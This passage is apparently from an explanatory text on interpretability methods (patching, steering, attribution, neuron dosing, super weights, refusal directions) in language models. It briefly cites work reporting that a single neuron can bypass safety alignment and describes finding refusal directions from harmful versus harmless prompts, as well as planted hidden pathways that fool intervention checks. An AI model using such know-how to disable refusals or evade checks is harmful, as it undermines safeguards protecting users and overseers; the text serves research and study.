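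Copying clean activations into a corrupt run (denoising) tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying corrupt activations into a clean run (noising) tests whether the component is necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

They illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron responds to the combination and raises the logit of "Prize". Noising shows that both the head and the neuron are necessary, but denoising shows that only the neuron is sufficient, because its clean activation already includes the head's effect. In the same way, patching a late component in Gaperon-8B could restore the French even if that component played no part in recognising the Latin.

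The corrupt run also has to be designed carefully. Kulumba and colleagues created theirs by replacing the embeddings of the trigger tokens, the vectors that enter the first layer, with random noise. They note that a model may still produce the right output if the noise is too weak, and may break down more generally if it is too strong. Even with suitable noise, copying in the clean output of a single middle-layer MLP typically gave negative recovery, between −5% and −20%. Kulumba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the clean activation and its corrupt surroundings, and don't conclude that these MLPs suppress French.

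### Steering

Steering along a direction $v$ with strength $\alpha$ changes the stream from $x$ to $x + \alpha v$. Steering can also multiply neurons' activations by a factor, as Arora and colleagues do. A factor of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 is zero ablation, and 2 doubles the neuron's usual effect.

Steering can show that a component is sufficient to cause a behaviour, but perhaps only at a strength that the model never reaches by itself. Dutta and colleagues tried pushes of roughly 8 to 32 standard deviations of each head's activations. Damage from such large pushes could explain the older method's poor result on MATH-500, so the best-decoding heads may still play a role in ordinary runs.

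Controls can rule out some of these explanations. When Dutta and colleagues kept their selected heads but pushed them in random directions, accuracy on MATH-500 was 39.7%, slightly below the baseline, so a push of that size was not enough by itself. On the easier word problems, accuracy was 65.0% without steering, 82.9% with eight heads steered, and 46.8% with the direction reversed. Steering one head raised it to 75.1%, over half of the gain from steering eight. This is evidence that one head can produce much of the effect, but not that the model normally relies on it.

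A failed attempt at steering is hard to interpret. In a check described in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), researchers steered a model towards a different answer just as it was about to answer, and none of 400 answers changed. Because the method failed even then, they drew no conclusion from their other steering results.

### Two detectors joined by OR or AND

Ablation and patching can give opposite results for the same component, depending on how the network combines it with other components. Consider a toy network with two detectors, A and B, whose activations are 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. A third neuron, F, takes both as input and pushes the output towards French, so that the logit difference is $6F - 2$. The trigger raises F from 0 to 1, which raises the logit difference from −2 to 4.

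F can combine the detectors in several ways. With an OR, either detector is enough, and $F = \min(1, A + B)$. With an AND, both are required, and $F = \max(0, A + B - 1)$. F can also be their average, $F = (A + B)/2$. The table gives the logit difference after each intervention.

| How F combines A and B | Ablate A in the clean run | Ablate A and B | Patch A into the corrupt run | Patch A and B |
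|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 4 (nothing lost) | −2 (all lost) | 4 (100% recovery) | 4 (100% recovery) |
| AND | −2 (all lost) | −2 (all lost) | −2 (0% recovery) | 4 (100% recovery) |
| Average | 1 (half lost) | −2 (all lost) | 1 (50% recovery) | 4 (100% recovery) |

In the OR network, either detector is sufficient on its own, so ablating one component at a time would make A and B look irrelevant, although together they are the only source of the signal. In the AND network, both detectors are necessary, so patching one component at a time into the corrupt run would miss them both. F passes both tests in every version, even though it receives information about the trigger only through A and B.

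Real models contain similar structures. Heimersheim and Nanda compare the AND to an attention head that depends on an earlier one, and the OR to redundant heads, including backup heads that activate when another is removed. A detector for a multi-token phrase plausibly resembles an AND, because part of the phrase should not be enough to activate it. Patching in one early component at a time could then miss necessary components.

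An OR also makes automatic searches unreliable. Many of them remove components one at a time and keep only those whose removal changes the output. In the toy network, such a search might remove A first, find no change and leave it out. With A gone, removing B changes the output, so the search keeps B. If it had started with B, it would have kept A instead. Two careful research groups could therefore locate the same behaviour in different components.

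In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) combined both tests to tell these cases apart in GPT-2 small. They classed a connection as part of an AND if only noising found it, as part of an OR if only denoising found it, and as additive if both found it. They then removed one or two connections to the same component. Removing one connection in an AND did about as much damage as removing two, while removing one in an OR did little. The connections in an OR almost always came from components with the same function. This classification works only if the noising and denoising searches return circuits of similar size, since otherwise many additive connections are misclassified.

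### Estimating effects from gradients

Activation patching needs a separate run for each component. Testing every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B at a single token position would take nearly 460,000 runs per prompt. Researchers therefore often estimate the effects from gradients, which measure how much the output changes when an activation changes very slightly.

The basic method is attribution patching. Let $a$ be a component's activation in the current run, $a'$ the activation that would replace it, and $m$ the measured output, such as a logit difference. The estimated effect of the replacement is

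$$\hat{\Delta} = (a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

Two forward runs provide the activations, and one backward pass provides the gradients for every component at once. If a neuron's activation would rise by 3 and the gradient is 0.5, the estimated change in the output is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The estimate is exact if the output depends linearly on the activation.

A component's gradient-based attribution score often doesn't match the effect of changing that component. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives a numerical example that fits the function $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$, which rises steeply and then levels off. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, $f$ rises by 0.993, but the gradient at $x = 1$ is only 0.034, so an estimate made there would put the effect of $x$ near zero. For the same reason, a neuron that switches a behaviour only when pushed far from its usual value can have a low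 attribution score.

Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient over the path between the two activations:

$$\text{IG} = (a - a') \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a' + t(a - a')} dt$$

This gives the contribution of having $a$ in place of $a'$. For the example function, the exact integral gives the correct value, 0.993. In practice researchers average over a few points, each of which requires a backward pass. Ten evenly spaced points ending at $x = 1$ give 0.77, which is far better than 0.034 but still too low. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) estimates that following the path separately for every attention head takes about 25 GPU-days per task for a model with eight billion parameters.

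RelP, short for relevance patching, needs only one backward pass. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the change in activation but replace the ordinary gradient with a coefficient that comes from a simplified version of the network. Arora and colleagues describe this version as a replacement model. It gives the same output on the current input, but some of its non-linear parts are frozen:

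- The normalisation step divides by a fixed number.
- Each attention head keeps the weights it gave to earlier positions.
- The activation function multiplies its input by a fixed factor.

Where two varying quantities are multiplied, as in the MLPs of newer models, the method halves the gradient so that it doesn't count the same contribution twice. The score is then

$$\text{RelP} = (a - a') \cdot \frac{\partial m_{\text{replacement}}}{\partial a}$$

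For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found a correlation of 0.956 between RelP scores and the results of activation patching, compared with 0.006 for ordinary attribution patching. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs. Freezing the attention weights also means that the scores miss any effect a component has by changing where a later head attends.

The method used to estimate each component's effect can affect conclusions about where a behaviour is located. Arora and colleagues found neuron circuits for subject-verb agreement that were as small as the latent circuits, but only when they used RelP. The neuron circuits they found in the same model with integrated gradients were somewhat larger, because that method was worse at picking out the neurons that mattered.

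Zhang and Wang measured the errors of attribution patching on fourteen combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects, depending on the combination. In GPT-2, one attention head that helps to detect repeated names ranked 7th by actual patching but only 27th by attribution patching. Most of the error came from how the rest of the network responds to a change, and little from the component itself. Adding a term for the curvature of this response, in several small steps, cut the error for Llama-3.1-8B from 20% to 4% on a task about names, but only from 53% to 49% on factual recall.

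Gradients can also miss a component that affects the output both directly and through later components. *AtP* (2024) describes how these two effects can cancel in the gradient. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, actually patch a small sample of components and use the errors to correct the other estimates, which lowers the error on a single prompt by up to 26%. Attribution scores are best used to choose which components to actually patch, though they may miss an important one.

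### Testing a whole circuit

Once researchers have a candidate circuit, they can test all of its parts together. Two common measures are faithfulness and completeness. Let $m(M)$ be the average logit difference of the full model, $m(C)$ the value when everything outside circuit $C$ is ablated, $m(\overline{C})$ the value when the circuit itself is ablated, and $m(\varnothing)$ the value when everything is. Arora and colleagues, who use mean ablation, define

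$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\overline{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it produces the whole behaviour by itself. Its completeness is 0, because none of the behaviour remains without it. The name "completeness" is confusing, since a lower number means a more complete circuit.

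The toy network shows why both measures are needed. Suppose F stays in place and the candidate circuit consists of detector A alone. In the OR network, the circuit's faithfulness is a perfect 1, but its completeness is also 1 instead of the ideal 0, because B can produce the behaviour without A. In the AND network, its completeness is the ideal 0, but its faithfulness is also 0. Only a circuit with both detectors gets the right score on both measures in both networks.

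A circuit can score well and still leave out much of the mechanism. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that some attention heads consistently work against the correct answer. Suppose helpful components add 8 to the logit difference and harmful ones subtract 2, for a total of 6. A circuit with three quarters of the helpful contribution and none of the harmful components also reaches 6, so its faithfulness is 1.

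Faithfulness also depends on the prompts. A circuit found on one sentence template may fail on another, so the test should include prompts that weren't used to find the circuit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls for several kinds of evidence together: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement for the circuit preserves it, and the effect holds on new examples.

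### Searching for a sufficient set of neurons

Some researchers look directly for a small set of neurons that is enough to produce an output. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WASD*, give a formal definition of such a set. They begin with a predicate, which requires neuron $v$ to have activation $a$. A rule $r$ is a set of predicates that must all hold, and $\text{do}(r)$ means fixing those neurons at the required values. For a prompt $x$, they consider a neighbourhood $\mathcal{N}(x)$ of slightly edited prompts $x'$. If $f$ gives the model's output, the precision of the rule is the probability that the output stays the same:

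$$\text{Prec}(r, x) = P_{x' \sim \mathcal{N}(x)}\big[f(x' \mid \text{do}(r)) = f(x)\big]$$

The rule is sufficient if its precision is at least a threshold $\tau$. Yu and colleagues set $\tau$ at 0.9, so fixing the neurons must preserve the original output on at least 90% of the edited prompts.

One way to find a small rule is to rank neurons by attribution score and go down the list, keeping each neuron that raises the rule's precision. The search stops when precision reaches 90%, and the next step is to try dropping neurons that are no longer needed. The resulting rule is short but not necessarily the shortest, and there may be other short rules.

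Yu and colleagues tested the method on Gemma-2-2B. The rules for classifying sentence sentiment had an average precision of 91.9% and contained 1.5 neurons on average. The rules for completing factual statements averaged 92.6% precision and 2.8 neurons. Fixing the three, five or ten neurons with the highest attribution scores preserved the output only 31% to 50% of the time. This is good evidence that the neurons with the highest attribution scores aren't always sufficient to preserve the output. The rules' precision is less surprising, since the search continues until precision reaches 90%.

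In a second experiment, they used four Chinese prompts to search for neurons that keep the output in Chinese. They then fixed these neurons while the model completed English statements. The output was in Chinese 89.4% of the time, compared with 60.4% for prompting and 14.8% for fixing neurons with high attribution scores.

The rules identify extreme states of one to three "neurons" that force an output. These "neurons" belong to a replacement model, in which trained components approximate parts of Gemma, so they are closer to the latents of a sparse autoencoder. Yu and colleagues fix each one at 6.5 times the highest activation they recorded for it, and the model may never enter such a state when it writes Chinese by itself. The results therefore don't show that one to three of Gemma's own neurons normally control its output.

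The definition also falls short for conditional behaviours. Suppose fixing one neuron makes the model answer "positive" to every sentence. This rule has a precision of 100% for any sentence the model already considers positive, even if the neuron has nothing to do with recognising sentiment. Precision measures whether fixing the neurons keeps the output the same. To find out whether the neurons normally link the condition to the behaviour, a researcher would also have to record their activations with and without the condition, and ablate them when the condition is present.

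## Can a single neuron switch a behaviour?

The units that kept Gemma-2-2B writing in Chinese in the *WASD* experiments belonged to a replacement model. Liu's *Leverage Is Not Reach* (June 2026) tests the models' own neurons. Liu adds a multiple of one neuron's write vector to the residual stream while the model generates text, then checks whether the behaviour changes. In most models, this is the same as fixing the neuron's activation at an unusual value.

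Liu calls the multiple a dose. A small dose does nothing, a medium one works, and a large one makes the model's text turn into repetition or gibberish.

### English into Chinese, addition into multiplication

One of Liu's two main examples is a neuron in layer 25 of 36 that switches Qwen3-4B from English to Chinese. With a suitable dose, the model answered all twelve English test prompts in Chinese. When asked "What is a computer?", it replied in fluent Chinese that a computer is a tool that performs tasks electronically.

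The switch worked regardless of the prompt's wording, even when the prompt included an instruction to answer only in English. None of the prompts led to Chinese without the dose. Liu also tried ten random neurons from the same layer with write vectors of similar length. None of them produced Chinese, and the model kept writing good English. So the switch depends on the direction of the dose, not just its size. The sign matters too, since the language neuron works only when Liu subtracts its write vector. This corresponds to a negative activation, which is possible in Qwen and Llama models.

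At most working doses, the first token was Chinese. Near the weakest working dose, the model started in English and switched to Chinese later. As Liu raised the dose slightly, the delay fell from 96 tokens to 24, 8, 3 and then 1. Once the model was writing Chinese, it usually continued after Liu stopped the dose. The Chinese text already written explains this better than the idea that the neuron stores the choice of language. When Liu gave the model a Chinese opening and no dose, it continued in Chinese on 11 of 12 prompts.

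The other main example is a neuron in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. Given "3 + 4 =", the dosed model writes "3 × 4 = 12". This case is especially clean because checking whether the answer is the product takes no judgement. Examples of addition in the prompt did not prevent the switch, and dosing ten random neurons from the same layer left the sums correct. The multiplication mostly stopped when the dosing stopped, unlike the Chinese output.

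The arithmetic neuron's effect is delayed. The product did not appear within the first six tokens at any of thirteen doses. It appeared by the eighth token, and larger doses did not make it appear sooner, so a researcher who looked only at the next token would have missed this neuron.

It would also be wrong to conclude that the neuron multiplies. The rest of the network works out that three times four is twelve, and the dose only tips the model towards that operation. Liu describes this as selecting a behaviour that the model already has. The dose doesn't even complete the selection by itself. When Liu compared the two answers as fixed strings, the dose brought the product's log-probability from 3.5 below the sum's to about 0.4 below, but never above it. Only when the model wrote freely, with each token influencing the next, did the product win. (Products tend to have more digits than sums,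 which counts against them in the comparison of fixed strings.)

Liu found a few more such neurons. One in Qwen3.5-2B makes the model call every simple sum "mathematically impossible", including 46 + 84. Before this work, controlling the output language usually took many neurons. *Language Arithmetics* (2025), for instance, reports controlling it by activating sets of language-specific neurons, but barely examines how fluent the resulting text is.

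Amplifying a language neuron too strongly makes the model repeat Chinese characters endlessly. A program that counts Chinese characters would record that as a success, even though the text isn't fluent. Liu therefore counts a switch only if the text is varied enough, which for Chinese means that a large enough share of its characters are distinct.

### How large is a dose?

The same dose can be small for one neuron and large for another, because write vectors and the residual stream they are added to both vary in length. Later layers normalise the stream before they use it, which removes its length and keeps its direction. The effect of a dose therefore depends on how far it turns the stream towards the write vector.

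Let $r$ be the stream at the neuron's layer, $v$ the write vector and $t$ the dose, so that the new stream is $r + tv$. Liu defines a budget $B$ and measures the dose as a fraction $g$ of it:

$$B = \frac{\|r\|}{\|v\|}, \qquad g = \frac{t}{B} = \frac{t\,\|v\|}{\|r\|}$$

At $g = 1$, the added vector is exactly as long as the stream. For nearly all neurons, $v$ is almost perpendicular to $r$ before the intervention. The vectors $r$ and $tv$ are then the two short sides of a right-angled triangle, and the new stream is the long side, with length $\sqrt{\|r\|^2 + t^2\|v\|^2}$. The alignment is the cosine of the angle $\theta$ between the new stream and $v$, which is the side along $v$ divided by the long side. Dividing top and bottom by $\|r\|$ gives

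$$\cos\theta = \frac{t\,\|v\|}{\sqrt{\|r\|^2 + t^2\|v\|^2}} = \frac{g}{\sqrt{1+g^2}}$$

Suppose the stream has length 100 and the write vector has length 2, so the budget is 50. After normalisation, the original stream keeps $1/\sqrt{1+g^2}$ of its former strength.

| Dose $t$ | $g$ | Alignment | Original stream keeps | Typical result in Qwen and Llama models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | Normal behaviour |
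| 16.5 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.95 | Language or arithmetic is about to switch |
| 50 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | Switched, text still coherent |
| 75 | 1.5 | 0.83 | 0.55 | Text is about to collapse |

At the switching point, the stream has turned by only 18 degrees and kept almost all of its original content, so the model can still answer the question, but in Chinese. At the point of collapse, it has turned by 56 degrees, and later layers receive more of the write vector than of anything the model has computed about the prompt.

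Liu's measurements in six models matched the formula to two decimal places. This is expected when the vectors are perpendicular, because the formula then follows from geometry, and Liu found that they nearly always are. A few neurons are already noticeably aligned before any dose and need a corrected formula.

Differences in budget help explain why earlier experiments with fixed doses disagreed. At a dose of 30, three neurons with budgets of 200, 50 and 10 would reach alignments of 0.15, 0.51 and 0.95. An experimenter would call the first inert, the second a controller and the third destructive, though all three might control a behaviour at the right dose. Liu found a real neuron of the third kind, which looked purely destructive at a fixed dose but gave clean control when the dose was proportional to its budget.

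### Control has to come before collapse

Two thresholds now decide whether a neuron can control a behaviour. One is the alignment at which the behaviour switches, which Liu calls the trigger (not to be confused with a trigger phrase). The other is the alignment at which the text collapses, the ceiling. Coherent control requires

$$\cos\theta_{\text{switch}} < \cos\theta_{\text{collapse}}$$

For the language neuron, the values are about 0.32 and 0.84. In terms of $g$, control begins at about 0.34 and ends at about 1.55, so the largest usable dose is more than four times the smallest. If the second value were lower than the first, no dose would work, because any dose strong enough to switch the language would already have destroyed the text.

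Liu admits that this condition is close to a definition, because "coherent control" means that the behaviour has switched and the text has not collapsed. It becomes a theory only if researchers can predict the thresholds before giving any dose.

This partly works for the collapse threshold. Liu dosed 24 random neurons in each of six models. In the five Qwen and Llama models, each model's average collapse point was between 1.37 and 1.65 times the budget. In Gemma-3-4B, it was 0.31 times the budget.

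The switching threshold is around 0.3 for language and arithmetic and about 0.6 for the neuron that triggers claims that a sum is impossible. It also varies with the layer and the number of tokens, since an alignment of 0.20 produces Chinese after 96 tokens. Liu tried to predict the threshold from the effect of very small doses and from the curvature of the model's response. Neither attempt succeeded, so the threshold still has to come from an experiment or from a rough guess based on similar behaviours.

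Liu then tested the theory on fifteen other neurons in five models, recording the predictions before intervening on any of them. The predicted collapse thresholds were off by 0.14 on average, and by about half that when Liu left out the last fifth of each model's layers. The predictions of whether coherent control was possible were right for 11 of the 15 neurons.

Neither number is strong evidence. Control was possible for ten of the fifteen, so someone who always predicted "possible" would have been right ten times. The collapse predictions barely distinguish between neurons within a model family. They all lay between 0.74 and 0.93 for the Qwen and Llama neurons, and predicting 0.83 for each of these and 0.30 for the two Gemma neurons would have given the same average error of 0.14. The budget does add a conversion from alignment to dose, which a researcher can use to estimate how hard to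 push a particular neuron. This is useful, but more modest than a law that predicts which neurons control which behaviours.

Two of the wrong verdicts concerned neurons in the last few layers, where no dose that kept the output coherent had any effect. Liu argues that too few layers remain to turn the push into a change of behaviour. This is plausible, but Liu had decided in advance not to count such cases against the theory, because they have no switching threshold to compare, and that exemption makes the theory hard to refute.

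### Why a gradient ranking misses these neurons

Liu compared two ways of choosing which neurons to adjust in Qwen2.5-3B, a ranking by gradient-based attribution scores and a contrastive filter. The test used a behaviour that four neurons were each known to control on their own. The filter favours neurons whose activations differ between two contrasting sets of prompts, and drops those likely to make the text collapse.

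The twenty neurons with the highest gradient scores included none of the four controllers, and fifteen of the twenty had no effect. The filter kept nineteen neurons, including all four controllers.

The length of the write vectors partly explains this. The gradient score is the slope of the output measure along $v$, so for a given direction it doubles when $v$ is twice as long. But a longer write vector also means a smaller budget. Within a layer, a gradient ranking therefore tends to favour neurons that cause collapse at small doses.

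The more important reason is that the slope at zero alignment can be a bad guide to what happens at higher alignment. Let $M$ be the model's score for Chinese minus its score for English, and let $c$ be the alignment. Suppose $M = c - 0.9$ for neuron P and $M = 10c^2 - 0.9$ for neuron Q. At $c = 0$, the slope is 1 for P and 0 for Q, so a gradient ranking puts P first and Q last. Yet with Q, Chinese scores higher than English once $c$ exceeds 0.3, while with P this happens only once $c$ exceeds 0.9, by which point the text has collapsed.

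A real neuron can resemble Q if its write vector doesn't itself favour Chinese words. The neuron changes the residual stream, and later layers turn that change into Chinese output only once it is large enough. Liu's language neuron is in the bottom few percent of the gradient ranking, and the arithmetic neuron came last in a pool of 61.

The curve for Q is only an illustration, however. Liu found that searching for strongly curved responses works no better. In two Qwen models, the neurons with the most curvature did not turn addition into multiplication. The comparison with the filter also has limits. Liu finds candidates by contrastive screening, so the list of known controllers may favour a contrastive method. Liu also tested only the simple gradient, and integrated gradients might have done better.

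### Behaviours for which no switch turned up

Liu also looked for a neuron that makes Llama-3.1-8B answer in JSON instead of prose, searching all 57,344 neurons in four of the model's 32 layers. JSON is a data format that begins with a brace or bracket, so Liu measured how much dosing each neuron raised the score of an opening brace or bracket as the first token. Liu then tested the 24 neurons in each layer that raised it most by having the model generate whole answers.

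Activating a single neuron evidently forces an opening brace more easily than a consistent JSON format. Many neurons favoured the brace, and one produced it on half of its prompts. But no neuron produced valid JSON on more than one in four prompts, even though the model wrote valid JSON on all six prompts that asked for it.

This result is weaker than the figure of 57,344 suggests, because the search generated text for only 96 of those neurons and ruled out the rest based on a single token. The arithmetic neuron would fail such a test, since its effect takes about eight tokens to appear. Liu thinks the first token is the right place to look for JSON, but this test would miss a neuron that made the model write a short introduction before the JSON. A separate search used full generations and also found nothing, but it covered only 1,200 neurons, about 0.25% of those in the model.

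Sorting gave another negative result. Liu asked for lists in ascending order and looked for a neuron that reversed the order. The best of 1,200 neurons succeeded on two lists out of twelve (17%). Both lists happened to start with their largest number, as in 9, 5, 1, 7, 3, and pushing many unrelated neurons made the model continue downwards from there. On the other lists, pushing a neuron mostly scrambled the order. The apparent switch came from the prompts, and a researcher who tested only lists like those two could have reported a sorting neuron.

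Of these four harmless behaviours, language and arithmetic had a single-neuron switch, and Liu found none for the other two. Refusal may have one too. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (Kazemi, Chegini and Safi, 2026) reported that one neuron can gate refusal in each of seven models. Liu's positive cases are all choices between a few ready-made modes, such as English or Chinese. Single-neuron switches may exist mainly for choices of this kind, though four behaviours are far too few to establish a rule.

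### Why one Gemma neuron can't push hard enough

In Gemma-3-4B, single neurons fail to switch the behaviour because the model normalises the output of each feed-forward block before adding it to the residual stream. This limits the length of the output vector, no matter how active the block's neurons are. The limit has little to do with the behaviour itself, and most models don't have it because they add the output directly.

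Suppose the stream has length 100 and the normalised block output has length at most 19. If a researcher raises one neuron's activation a hundredfold, the block's output will consist almost entirely of that neuron's write vector, but its length still can't exceed 19, so $g$ can't exceed 0.19. Liu measured about the same limit in Gemma. The four Gemma neurons tested never exceeded an alignment of 0.19, while neurons in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-2B could reach 0.9 or more.

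A researcher can bypass the normalisation by adding the write vector directly to the stream. The alignment then rises as high as in other models, but Gemma's text collapses at an alignment of about 0.3, which is where the language and arithmetic neurons in other models begin to work. Liu links this fragility to the fact that almost all of the length of Gemma's stream comes from a single dimension. If that dimension contributes 100 and the others together contribute 10, an added vector of length 31 is small compared with the whole stream but about three times as large as the contribution of the other dimensions.

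Gemma's normalisation limits what an experimenter can do with one neuron, but it doesn't show which neurons Gemma uses when nobody interferes. The limit is therefore not evidence that Gemma spreads its behaviours over more neurons than Qwen does.

### Parts that only break the model

Some tiny parts of a network have an enormous effect without switching a particular behaviour on or off. In the most extreme known case, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set a single weight of Llama-7B to zero. This weight is one entry in the write vector of one neuron in layer 2. Average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70% to 35%, close to guessing. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose from 5.7 to over 1,200 on Wikipedia articles. Removing 7,000 other unusually large weights, some of them larger than this one, reduced accuracy by less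 than one percentage point.

They call such a number a super weight. It produces a huge activation at one fixed place in the stream, and this activation stays the same size through all later layers, whatever the prompt. Restoring the activation after removing the weight brought accuracy back to about 50%, so losing the activation explains only part of the damage. Without the weight, the model becomes more likely to predict words like "the". After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gives "cold" a probability of 81%, while the damaged model's top prediction is "the", at only 9%.

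A model needs a super weight to answer in Chinese, but needs it just as much to finish a sentence about winter. The super weight's activation hardly varies from prompt to prompt, so it can't indicate whether any condition holds. To avoid mistaking a super weight for a switch, researchers can check whether unrelated behaviours survive its removal.

It is unclear how common super weights are. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, removed the weights at published positions in five models, and predictions collapsed in all of them. In OLMo-7B, for example, perplexity rose from 9.6 to about 42,000. In five other models they removed the largest weights, which had no measurable effect. They conclude that not all models have this weakness. But the original method finds super weights by spikes in activations rather than by weight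 size, so the second group of models may have super weights that the search by size missed.

Neurons can also be critical only as a group. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that silencing any one of a model's critical neurons has little effect, while silencing all of them makes the model collapse suddenly. This resembles the toy network with two detectors joined by OR.

### A forced behaviour and the model's own switch

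Liu's dosing experiments show that the language neuron is sufficient to make Qwen3-4B produce Chinese, but not that the model uses this neuron when it answers a Chinese question in Chinese.

In ordinary use, a controller neuron probably pushes the stream much less than an experimenter's dose does. Without a dose, the alignment between the stream and the controller's write vector is usually close to zero, while a switch takes about 0.3. Liu estimates that even neurons selected for responding to the contrast in the prompts contribute little by themselves. A controller might still matter as one of many neurons that push the same way.

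An intervention can also put the network in a state it never enters on its own. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that several standard interventions do this regularly, even replacing an activation with its reconstruction from a sparse autoencoder. They show how this happens with simple geometry. Suppose two neurons' activations always lie within a circle of radius 1, and that (1, 0) and (0, 1) both occur. Copying the first number of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which never occurs because it is 1.41 from the centre, even though each neuron's value is normal on its own.

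Such a state is harmless if later layers ignore what is unusual about it. It is a problem if it activates a route through the network that ordinary inputs never use and that happens to give the expected answer. Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on the claim being made. Any route is enough to show that a neuron *can* produce Chinese, but only the usual route can show that the model normally chooses Chinese through that neuron.

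In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026; a different Liu) deliberately built such routes into four language models. These hidden pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt and became active only when an intervention pushed later layers outside their normal range. The models had to choose between "is" and "are" or between "he" and "she". Because the researchers could turn the pathways off, they knew which successful interventions had depended on them.

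On the pronoun task, the common measures of how far an altered activation lies from natural ones did worse than chance at detecting these false successes. Interventions that succeeded by the planted route tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine successes were.

Liu and Chen got better results from a different check, in which they repeated the intervention while keeping every later neuron within the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer. If the answer depended on unusual activity in later neurons, this should remove much of the preference for it. The check identified false successes well when individual neurons had left their normal range. It was much less reliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal, as in the circle example.

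In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, the check found unusual activity behind at most 0.8% of successful interventions. In Qwen2.5-7B, it flagged about 30% of the successes on "is" and "are" for one method, which the researchers had deliberately prevented from using the directions that carry the genuine signal. Ordinary interventions may therefore seldom succeed through unusual activity. But none of these interventions changed a single neuron's activation by a large amount, and the check can miss abnormal combinations of activity.

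To find out whether a neuron is the model's own switch, researchers have to work with the values it takes in ordinary runs. Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, combine ablation and patching with a third test, restoration, in which they disturb the condition and then return the neurons to their original values. For the language neuron, the relevant experiments would be these:

| Experiment | What to do | Evidence for normal use |
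|---|---|---|
| Recording | Compare the neuron's activation on ordinary Chinese and English questions | It differs, and in the direction of the effective dose |
| Ablation | On a Chinese question, give the neuron its value from an English one | The answer is no longer in Chinese |
| Patching | On an English question, give the neuron its value from a Chinese one | The answer moves towards Chinese |
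| Restoration | Disturb a Chinese question until the answer is no longer Chinese, then restore the neuron's value | Chinese returns |
| Range check | Dose the neuron while later neurons stay within their normal range for Chinese answers | The answer is still in Chinese |

Recording and the range check can't show on their own whether the neuron normally switches the behaviour. A neuron might respond to Chinese without affecting the answer, and a dose might act through the normal route from layer 25 onwards even if something else usually starts the process. Ablation and patching are more direct tests, but as the OR and AND networks showed, one negative result does not rule the neuron out.

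*Leverage Is Not Reach* does not report ablating the language neuron on Chinese questions. The nearest evidence is in *Perturbation Probing*, which examines the same model. Liu and colleagues ranked neurons by their response to the language of the prompt and their direct effect on Chinese and English words. When they removed up to 200 of these neurons while the model answered English questions, no answers came out in Chinese. They also ran the test on Chinese questions in Qwen2.5-3B, and the answers stayed in Chinese. They infer that attention heads, rather than a few neurons, normally determine the language.

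This makes it less likely that a single neuron is usually the switch, but it does not test the neuron in layer 25. The fifty highest-ranked neurons in Qwen3-4B were all in layers 32 to 35. A ranking by direct effect on the output words would also tend to miss a neuron that acts through later layers, as Liu's controllers do. Removing neurons from an English run shows whether the model needs them to stay in English. Testing whether it needs the layer-25 neuron to write Chinese would require removing that neuron from a Chinese run.

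## Can one direction in activation space control a behaviour?

Liu's doses pushed activations along a neuron's write vector, which is a direction, so if one neuron can switch a behaviour, one direction can too. But a direction that switches a behaviour need not correspond to a single neuron, because most directions match no neuron's write vector. Researchers usually find these directions without looking at neurons.

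### A direction from two averages

The usual method is a difference of means. The researcher runs the model on inputs where the condition holds ($D_+$) and inputs where it doesn't ($D_-$), and records the stream $x$ at the same layer $l$ and token position $i$ each time. The direction is the average over the first set minus the average over the second:

$$v_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{p \in D_+} x_i^{(l)}(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{p \in D_-} x_i^{(l)}(p)$$

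For refusal, $D_+$ usually contains harmful requests and $D_-$ harmless ones. Averaging cancels much of what varies from request to request, such as the topic, and keeps what differs consistently between the sets. If the harmful requests are also longer, the direction will partly encode length. The method needs little data. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) uses 32 prompts of each kind.

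The formula gives a different vector for every layer and position, so a model with 32 layers and five candidate positions has 160 candidate vectors. Researchers test them on a separate set of prompts and keep one that works well. "The refusal direction" is therefore chosen from many candidates, and others may work almost as well.

A linear classifier trained on the same activations generally gives yet another direction. The difference of means joins the centres of the two groups and ignores the spread within each group, while a classifier gives less weight to axes with more spread. Suppose the centres are 4 apart on one axis and 2 apart on another, and the standard deviation within each group is 4 on the first axis and 1 on the second. The difference of means is (4, 2). The best linear classifier divides each entry by the variance on its axis, which gives (4/16, 2/1) = (0.25, 2). The cosine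 of the angle between these two vectors is only 0.55.

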